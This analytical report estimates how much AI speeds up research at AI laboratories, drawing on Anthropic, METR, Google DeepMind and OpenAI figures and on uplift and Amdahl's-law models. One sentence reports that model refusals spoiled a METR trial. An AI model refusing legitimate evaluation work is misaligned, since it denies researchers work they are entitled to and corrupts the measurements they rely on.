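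Parts of AI research are easy to check for the same reason. In METR's pilot with a fine-tuning script, a program could measure how fast each version ran. A laboratory can similarly let agents try thousands of ways to speed up a calculation on its chips and keep only those that give the right answer faster, without anyone having to read the failed attempts.

Checking the short version of the Riemann proof took hours of computing and settled permanently whether it was correct. A new training method is harder to check. The laboratory has to train a model with it, which uses scarce experiment compute, and the score varies somewhat from run to run. The method may also raise the score without improving what the researchers care about, or work in a small model but not transfer cleanly to a large one, as happened in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models. Finding out whether it helps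 a frontier model can require a large training run, and a later model may need another.

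## What AI laboratories report about their own speed

Outsiders see little of how AI companies develop new models, so most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up that work comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has published the most detail. It has reported a 52-fold gain on one programming exercise, an eightfold rise in merged code and a fourfold gain in its researchers' estimates of their own output. Yet as late as August 2026, it said publicly that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

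### Code and experiments at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code. The amount of code each engineer merged stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025. It rose more steeply in 2026, once the models could work unattended for longer, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter.

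Together, these figures suggest that Claude's true share of the code is well above 80%. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. Few engineers can be writing more by hand than they did then, and some have stopped. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its method misses some of Claude's code, and that the code not credited to Claude includes files that other programs generate.

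Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Reducing the errors was useful, but Anthropic had not thought it worth four years of an engineer's time.

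Claude also needs less correction than it used to. Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether sessions with its coding agent succeeded without the user having to correct the agent. On the most open-ended problems, 76% of sessions did in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Part of the rise may come from staff learning which problems to hand over and how to describe them.

The largest gains are on experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same tests. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

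Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and that nobody should read them as a speedup in real training. Comparing models is more informative, because they all start from the same code. But a program can score every attempt at this exercise within moments, which is rarely possible in research.

The agents that worked on supervising stronger models were also scored, in their case on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while the two human researchers closed 23%. But the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the comparison partly reflects the extra working time.

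### Checking code and choosing the next step

As writing code and running experiments took less of people's time, they found it harder to keep up with checking work and choosing among ideas. Besides the bottleneck in code review, Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and proposals than the company can pursue. It has tested whether Claude can take over some of this work.

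Anthropic looked back at past changes to its code and found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, before they reached users. People had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them is useful. But the analysis left out the bugs that people did catch, and the automated reviewer might miss many of those. The result therefore better supports adding the reviewer to human review than replacing people with it. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which could lengthen the review queue by sending sound changes back.

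The test of research judgment used real sessions from January to March 2026, in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI's or the researcher's next step was better.

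Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. The sample included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

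The two results can give a rough idea of how Claude would do across a whole project. If researchers choose badly a fraction *q* of the time, and the two samples represent bad and good choices fairly, then the share of steps on which Claude would choose better is

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

If researchers choose badly at 10% of steps, Claude would choose better than they do at about 24% of steps. For Claude to choose better at half of the steps, researchers would have to choose badly at 68% of them. A laboratory would therefore probably do worse if it let Claude make every choice, but a researcher who asked for Claude's suggestion and could recognise a better idea would benefit.

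The improvement between models is stronger evidence than either percentage alone, because both models faced the same 129 moments. With a sample of that size, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The judge was also a Claude model. The second set of moments was partly a check on whether it favoured Claude's answers, and it favoured the researchers there, which suggests that it doesn't automatically favour Claude.

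Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up the company's work even if AI's judgment never became good. It believes most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, each person can steer many more projects. This argument assumes that there is enough computing power for the extra projects and that people can judge results as fast as the projects produce them.

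### Why Anthropic saw no doubling in April or June

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes what the model can do and how the company tested its safety. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, which it described as compressing two years of progress into one. Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than the past trend predicted, but Anthropic attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI speeding up its research. The company was less confident in its overall conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

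This conclusion is compatible with the fourfold gain that research staff reported in March, partly because the two concern different periods. Staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, when much of the work on it must already have been finished, so its quality on release depended mainly on how much older models had helped. The staff estimated how much Mythos Preview helped them, which would show up only in later models.

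The survey may also have overstated the gain. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. In May, METR (2026) said an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, was little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from unreleased models. That figure may reflect better models, but the problem of getting accurate answers applies to it too.

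Anthropic (2026) again concluded that it had not crossed the threshold in its June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Its evidence on the rate of progress came from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and both models were 6 points above the trend line. The index would then have jumped once and gone back to rising at its old pace. If the pace had doubled and stayed there, each new model would be further above the line than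 the last.

But two months is a short time to see the difference. At double the old pace, Mythos 5 would have been only 2.5 points further above the line in this example, and ordinary variation between models could easily hide that. The June result was therefore good evidence against a very large acceleration but weak evidence against a doubling.

The finding that Mythos 5 couldn't replace senior researchers is even weaker evidence about speed. AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it, as METR had pointed out in objecting to the February risk report's argument.

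### How the estimate rose to about two

Anthropic's public position changed little over the summer. Its August risk report described a significant speedup in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

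METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Later system cards reported larger speedups. Mowshowitz reports that the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and that a card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models put it at about 1.7. METR's November assessment raised the estimate to about 1.9 by including recent models that Anthropic had not released.

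The unreleased models kept rising above the old trend line, which a single jump in progress can't explain. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so delaying or withholding a release didn't distort the trend.

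METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

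When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where AI tends to improve fastest, so Anthropic's models may not be improving as fast on open-ended work.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

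Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may therefore depend on how much of the doubling must come from AI. In June, it looked for a doubling it could attribute to AI, and 1.7 would fall short. The policy that took effect in July requires overall progress to double, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

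The result surprised some forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks he and others should have expected more.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but that people remained involved.

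The News International reports from the same document that AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes that were at least about three quarters AI work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet around 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If the 91% and 88% figures describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of changes were mostly AI work and also needed repeated input from a person.

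The 88% figure could help explain why so much AI-written code led to so little acceleration. If AI took over 12% of changes completely, and the other 88% took as much of people's time as before, engineers could make only 1.14 times as many changes. The true gain is probably larger, since guiding an AI usually takes less time than writing the code by hand. Its size depends on how much time this saves, which the 88% figure doesn't measure.

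Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression on 29 November, when he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in DeepMind's progress, both in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He did not claim that the process runs without people.

Both accounts could be accurate, because AI can do much of the work behind improvements without making them come faster. Suppose good ideas have become harder to find, so that the same staff would make 20% less progress this year than last. If AI makes them 25% more productive, progress continues at the same rate, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Kavukcuoglu and the safety report could then both be right that AI is a major factor and that there is no significant acceleration. For the same reason, AI could be contributing more at Anthropic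 than the company's acceleration suggests.

The two statements also describe different things. The safety report covered the pace of research up to about September, whereas Kavukcuoglu was partly explaining why Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their quick succession does not mean Google made four successive advances. Google was also planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and The News International reports no estimate from Kavukcuoglu of how much progress came from AI and how much from spending.

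The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a laboratory's progress. AI writes most of the production code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, while Google reported no significant speedup. The laboratories may organise their research differently or use AI for different parts of it. They may also measure progress differently, which would account for some of the gap.

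### OpenAI and the Codex repository

OpenAI stated that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown a hundredfold in six months. This figure measures how heavily its staff use AI, but not how much more they achieve with it. The share may have started near zero, and some of the agents' work may be of little value.

Outsiders can examine some of OpenAI's work because the company develops Codex, its coding agent, in a public repository. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to Codex. It asked three AI models from different companies to estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer working alone without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day. If a pull request took several days, Epoch AI divided its hours equally among them.

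| Quarter | Days of work in the sample | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On about 8% of days in the latest quarter, contributors did more than an unaided engineer could do in 24 hours of non-stop work. Epoch AI compares this with 2% in the same quarter of 2025, but that 2% represents only two days of work, and the share then fell below 1% before it rose. The share has grown about eightfold since late 2025, when the sample was much larger than in that earlier quarter. The rise began in early 2026, when output also surged at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

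The same table suggests that ordinary days changed less. On 75% of days in the latest quarter, the contributors' merged work would have taken an unaided engineer less than 12 hours. For someone who spent a full eight-hour day on it, the speedup was less than 1.5 times. The true speedup could be higher, because some contributors probably spent much of the day on private projects or in meetings.

Epoch AI regards its estimates as an upper limit on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently, rather than reproducing all this code by hand. In METR's terms, the study comes closest to measuring uplift on new tasks, which can greatly exceed the gain in value.

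The estimates are also uncertain. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so it is uncertain whether a particular day contained 24 hours' worth of work. The trend is more reliable, because the same three models judged every quarter and largely agreed on which pull requests were bigger. More detailed checks on 20 pull requests also barely changed the estimates.

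Building Codex is ordinary software engineering, though, so its contributors don't have to wait for a large training run to find out whether a change works. They are also probably good at using coding agents, since they make one. The study is therefore better evidence of how much AI can help a skilled software team than of how much it speeds up OpenAI's research.

### Commercial interests and redacted evidence

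Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell AI coding tools, so they benefit if customers believe that the tools make the companies' own engineers much more productive. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was studying it, which gave it another reason to appear to be moving fast. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also notes that Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down in an essay on 12 September. Evidence of rapid acceleration supports his case.

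Companies can also benefit from reporting less acceleration. If Anthropic reported a doubling, it would be announcing that it had crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy. Google's finding of no significant acceleration appeared in a safety document for a model it was releasing. Readers therefore can't correct for the companies' interests just by lowering every figure.

The August risk report is a rare case in which an outsider could compare public and private estimates, and the public one suggested less acceleration. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", accurately summarized a central estimate just below two, but left out that Anthropic found it plausible that the factor had already passed two. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

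METR has less at stake than the companies. It takes no payment for its assessments, but it needs AI companies' cooperation to do them, and the companies give it free access to their models. In its work at Anthropic, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but the company could remove confidential information from the published text. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

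Competition is a believable reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of what speeds up research would help rivals speed up theirs. But the redactions prevent readers from checking some of the most important conclusions. METR published its analysis of the index, but Cotra notes that the reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are missing. Mowshowitz says the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too, although Lorica reports that METR concluded no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

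The missing evidence might not settle these questions even if outside researchers could see it. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Outside researchers might still interpret it differently from METR or find errors.

A company could make its figures more useful without revealing how it does research. After the March staff survey, Redwood Research suggested that Anthropic publish its leaders' estimates of a precisely defined quantity, such as Jared Kaplan's estimate of the company's serial labour acceleration. Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, would still have a stake in the answer, but readers would know what the number meant and could compare it with how quickly the company's models later improved.

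## From more code to faster research: converting one figure into the next

In a July 2026 note, Kwa estimates how much more research value Anthropic's staff produce, starting from the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor that the company reported. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a formula for converting researcher uplift into research speed, and research speed into overall AI progress. Together, the two methods imply that eight times as much code makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, but different assumptions could change that estimate substantially.

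### Eight times the code, 2.8 times the research

Kwa's simplest model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and everything else. If coding took a fraction *b* of working time before AI, and the researcher now produces *M* times as much code, then

uplift = M^b

Kwa sets *b* at one half, roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable, and assumes AI helps only with coding. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83.

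The answer depends heavily on *b*, and Kwa has no data on how Anthropic's researchers used to spend their time. The uplift would be 2 if coding took a third of their time and 3.5 if it took 60%.

### Why the elasticity hardly changes the answer

*M*, the code output multiple, measures the increase in all the code a researcher produces. It differs from the coding speedup, the gain in code per hour, because researchers change how many hours they spend coding. *M* is the more useful starting point because researchers adjust those hours according to how useful they find extra code, so their total output already reflects its usefulness. If we knew only that researchers coded eight times as fast, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.78 to 4.5 for elasticities between 0 and 2.

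In the CES model, the code output multiple is the coding speedup *g* times the change in the share of time spent coding. If researchers divide their time in the best way, this works out as

M = g^e / U^(e − 1)

where *e* is the elasticity between coding and other work and *U* is the uplift. Combining this with the CES formula for uplift gives both *g* and *U* for any elasticity. The table assumes that *M* is 8 and *b* is one half. Its first row applies the equations to the elasticity of 0.25 from the GitHub study, and the other rows are Kwa's.

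| Elasticity | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 272 | 1.5% | 2.47 |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers soon have enough code, so they spend less time coding and more on the rest of their work. They can produce eight times as much code in that reduced time only if AI has made them 23 times as fast at coding. At an elasticity of 2, code replaces much of the other work, so researchers code for most of the day and need to be only about five times as fast to produce the same amount. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

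The agreement is partly a coincidence. A higher elasticity raises the estimate by making extra code more valuable, but also lowers it because a smaller coding speedup can then explain the eightfold rise. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that the two effects cancel when *M* is about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure. If code output reached 20 times its old level, the same equations would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

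The model also rules out strict complements. At an elasticity of 0, even instantaneous coding would only double researchers' output, and their code would double with it, so their code could not rise eightfold.

Kwa goes further and argues that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Anything lower would mean researchers code more than 23 times as fast as before and spend less than 17% of their time coding, and he finds both hard to believe. He suggests Anthropic could narrow down the elasticity by measuring how its researchers now spend their time.

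This argument depends on researchers choosing their work sensibly. Someone who is sure that code can't replace much other research could accept the eightfold rise and conclude that researchers are writing more code than they need. The total is consistent with both explanations.

### Why the GitHub estimate can be lower

Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 and Kwa's minimum of 0.5 relate different inputs, so they need not conflict. The low GitHub figure means that unreviewed changes are a poor substitute for a reviewer. Kwa's elasticity describes how well additional code can make up for less thinking, writing and discussion in a researcher's own work.

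A researcher can often use code without sending it through all those stages. A script that runs a hundred variations of an experiment can be valuable even if nobody releases it, and trying all hundred may partly replace careful thought about which one to try. An open-source project usually can't replace review in that way.

The two estimates also start at different points. Anthropic counts merged code, which has already passed whatever review the company requires, while the steepest shrinkage in the GitHub study came earlier, between lines of code and files changed. Kwa also lets researchers move their time to where it is most useful, which the GitHub model doesn't.

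Kwa's minimum is no better established than the GitHub figure, because it depends on a judgment about which coding speeds are believable. His model may also overstate the gain, because staff can't always move to whatever work is scarce.

### How much is the extra code worth?

The bigger problem for Kwa's estimate is that a line of code written in 2026 may be worth less than one written in 2024. With *b* at one half, the uplift falls below 2 if the eightfold rise in code is worth less than a fourfold rise in code of 2024 quality. For that to happen, more than half of the new code would have to be padding or nearly worthless.

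Some of the extra code is probably padding. Kwa's rough central estimate is that developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines with AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 8 by that leaves 4.4 times as much code, and an uplift of 2.1. But he doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's figure by more than about a factor of 2. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. The newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025, so most of the later increase should be real. He isn't confident of this, because researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it grow longer.

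Code that works as intended can still have little value. Suppose half of the new code is worth a tenth as much per line as the old. The eightfold rise is then worth 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 times the old output, the same loss as from wordiness. Kwa thinks code that nobody would have written by hand might be worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code, though the CES model already accounts for some of this loss when the elasticity is low.

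AI may also help less with the code that matters most. A mistake in a plotting script is easy to fix, while one in the code for a large training run can waste weeks of computing. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds, which he treats as complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI speeds up work on low-stakes code eightfold, it speeds up work on high-stakes code only twofold.

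If coding time was evenly split between the two kinds before AI, writing low-stakes code has to become about 23 times as fast to account for the eightfold rise, and writing high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then 2.49. Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time, which gives uplifts from 2.66 to 2.33. If he also allows for wordiness, the range drops to between 1.84 and 2.08.

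He thinks a more extreme version is unlikely, in which AI enormously sped up the writing of a small amount of low-stakes code and did nothing for the rest. People now write very little code by hand, and both METR's survey and the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial (METR, 2026) suggest substantial gains. This evidence doesn't measure Anthropic's uplift, but it does count against an uplift close to 1.

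People may also write code for reasons other than its value to research, such as because it's more fun than it used to be or because company policy encourages it. The software company that He and colleagues studied had ordered its engineers to double their pull requests, so a rise there wasn't evidence that the engineers thought the extra ones were worthwhile. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, whereas wordiness should reduce the real total by a roughly constant factor.

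The eightfold figure is also an average across contributors. If half of them produced 15 times as much code and the other half produced no more than before, the average would still be 8. Applying Kwa's formula to each half gives uplifts of 3.87 and 1, which average 2.44 rather than 2.83. The contributors also include people who don't do research. If they made most of the gains, research would have sped up less than the company's total suggests.

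The estimate could also be too low. If AI also made everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Code output was also still growing, and Kwa calculates that it may have passed ten times the old level by the end of the quarter. Considering all of this, he thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

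Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush reasons that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

### Other estimates of the uplift

Rush's hypothetical figures give almost exactly the 1.55 that Greenblatt estimated in April for Anthropic with Mythos Preview. For research engineering alone, Greenblatt estimated an uplift of about 1.75. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the model was announced, he estimated that AI had sped up research engineering about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by the spring. He believed well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would also pick a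 number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

METR suspected that the average answer of 4 in Anthropic's staff survey was too high, according to Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also found staff overestimating specific achievements by the model they were using. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that people had underrated.

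The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published estimates for coding alone in its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that AI sped up software engineers at AI companies by a factor of about 2. He considered both the Anthropic survey and a private estimate by Greenblatt, who by then put the uplift for all AI research labour at 1.7.

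Kokotajlo's estimate is hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise. Someone who spent half the week coding, became twice as fast and then spent the whole week coding would produce only four times as much code. Both figures can be right only if much of Anthropic's extra code is worth less than its old code, or if Anthropic's engineers gain far more than those at other AI companies.

If Greenblatt learned that the uplift really was 4, his median forecast for AI that can take over a leading company's coding would move from about four years away to 1.3 years. The forecast would change mainly because such a large uplift would show that AI is much further along than he had thought, and less because progress would be faster from then on.

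### From uplift to research speed and overall progress

To get from uplift to the rate of algorithmic progress, Redwood Research uses the formula

research speedup = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where *L* is the researcher uplift and *C* is the amount of experiment compute as a multiple of its level without AI. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that staff who worked ten times as fast with ten times as much experiment compute would make progress ten times as fast.

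If AI doesn't change the amount of compute available for experiments, *C* is 1 and only the first part of the formula matters. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 4 makes it 2.15 times as fast. If coding agents took a tenth of the chips away from experiments, both research speeds would fall by about 5%.

Greenblatt's split of two thirds algorithms and one third training compute then gives

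overall progress = 2/3 × research speedup + 1/3

Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. An uplift of 4 makes it about 1.75 times as fast, and Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 makes it 1.18 times as fast.

He is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The table shows how much the choice of exponent matters.

| | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
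|---|---|---|---|
| Overall progress with an uplift of 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Overall progress with an uplift of 2.83 | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
| Overall progress with an uplift of 4 | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| Uplift needed to double research speed | 10.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Uplift needed to double overall progress | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would already have doubled overall progress if the exponent were 0.7, but would have raised it by only a third if the exponent were 0.3.

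Kwa uses the formula to explain how a large uplift could be consistent with Anthropic's more modest account. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic described the acceleration from AI as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. An uplift of 2.83 fits that description because it doesn't double even the speed of research. To reach an uplift of 3.5 through coding alone, researchers would need to produce about 12 times as much useful code as before AI, and to reach 5.3, 28 times as much.

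Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because compute is roughly tripling every year, which by itself multiplies the input to research by about 1.6. If experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, the formula would give research 5.1 times as fast, though AI would contribute only a doubling. Some of that growth would only keep progress at its old pace, because chips were also multiplying quickly before AI helped with research, and new ideas get harder to find.

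### How much uplift would double AI progress?

Under the formula, reaching Anthropic's safety threshold, a doubling of overall progress, takes an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model, of which his own is a simplified version, as requiring about 8. In its April system card, Anthropic estimated that the doubling would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which is about 40 if the observed uplift was 4.

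Greenblatt is very sceptical that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of 40. His formula implies that such an uplift would make progress more than five times as fast, although he trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. He suggests that Anthropic may have meant that progress would double when the average answer in its staff survey reached 40. If staff greatly overstate their gains, the true uplift at that point could be much closer to his own figure.

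The three numbers are closer than they look, because the answer is so sensitive to the assumptions. If algorithms account for half of AI progress instead of two thirds, research has to become three times as fast to double overall progress, and the uplift needed rises from 5.3 to 7.4, close to Greenblatt's reading of the AI Futures model. If the labour exponent is also 0.3, the uplift needed rises to 39, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, so outsiders can't tell whether it made assumptions like these. But its estimate doesn't require an exponent that Greenblatt rules out.

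Part of the dispute may also be about how long the doubling has to last. Greenblatt calculates the immediate change in speed and leaves aside that further improvements become harder to find. Anthropic cites these diminishing returns as a reason that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than a doubling of productivity.

Suppose a laboratory's cumulative research input has been doubling every year, and AI suddenly makes its research twice as productive. At first, algorithms improve twice as fast. But the total input also grows faster, so doubling it again takes more and more research. After a year, algorithms are improving only 1.33 times as fast as they would have without AI, and after two years only 1.14 times as fast. To keep algorithms improving twice as fast, the uplift from AI has to keep rising. It may well rise as models improve, but we can't tell from a single survey whether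 it will.

### Checking the formula against measured progress

METR's October assessment of Anthropic provides a rough check. It implies that AI alone had made the company's models improve about 1.7 times as fast as before. Greenblatt's formula converts that to an uplift of about 3.7, or 2.8 if the labour exponent is 0.7.

Greenblatt's April estimate could still be right, because METR's figure is uncertain and Anthropic's models had improved since then. But if the uplift had still been 1.55 in October, the formula would predict progress only about 1.2 times as fast, even with the higher exponent. Either the uplift grew a lot in those six months, or extra labour contributes more to progress than the formula allows.

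The formula may also overstate how much labour helps. It gives labour and experiment compute an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough uplift can always make up for a shortage of chips. Greenblatt thinks this is closer to the truth than a model in which the two are strong complements, at least for moderate increases. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, an uplift of 4 would make research only 1.7 times as fast. Even an unlimited uplift could not make research more than 2.2 times as fast, or overall progress more than 1.8 times as fast, unless the laboratory got more chips or learned more from each experiment.

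## Whether automated AI research can escape its bottlenecks

AI has sped up research only modestly so far, partly because people still do much of the work. Amdahl's law implies that if people must do a share *h* of the work, research can go at most 1/*h* times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. The limit is 2 times as fast when people do half of the work, 10 times when they do a tenth and 100 times when they do a hundredth.

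The ceiling on overall speedup rises slowly at first. Suppose a laboratory automates another tenth of its original work each year. The ceiling is 2x after five years, 5x after eight and 10x after nine, and it disappears in the tenth year. Small gains today are therefore consistent with a steep rise later.

Anthropic may be near the start of such a curve. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite company figures showing that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the share measures working time, doing that 26% instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast. A later rise of about the same size, from 74% to 99%, would raise the maximum speedup from 3.8 times to 100 times.

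Near full automation, the AI's speed also starts to matter. The table shows how much faster research goes when AI does its share of the work 20 times as fast as people, 100 times as fast, or instantly.

| Share of work left to people | AI 20 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A tenth | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 17 | 50 | 100 |
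| None | 20 | 100 | no limit |

Going from AI that works 20 times as fast as people to AI that works 100 times as fast barely speeds up research while people do half of the work, but triples the overall speedup once they do only a hundredth. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones similarly argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

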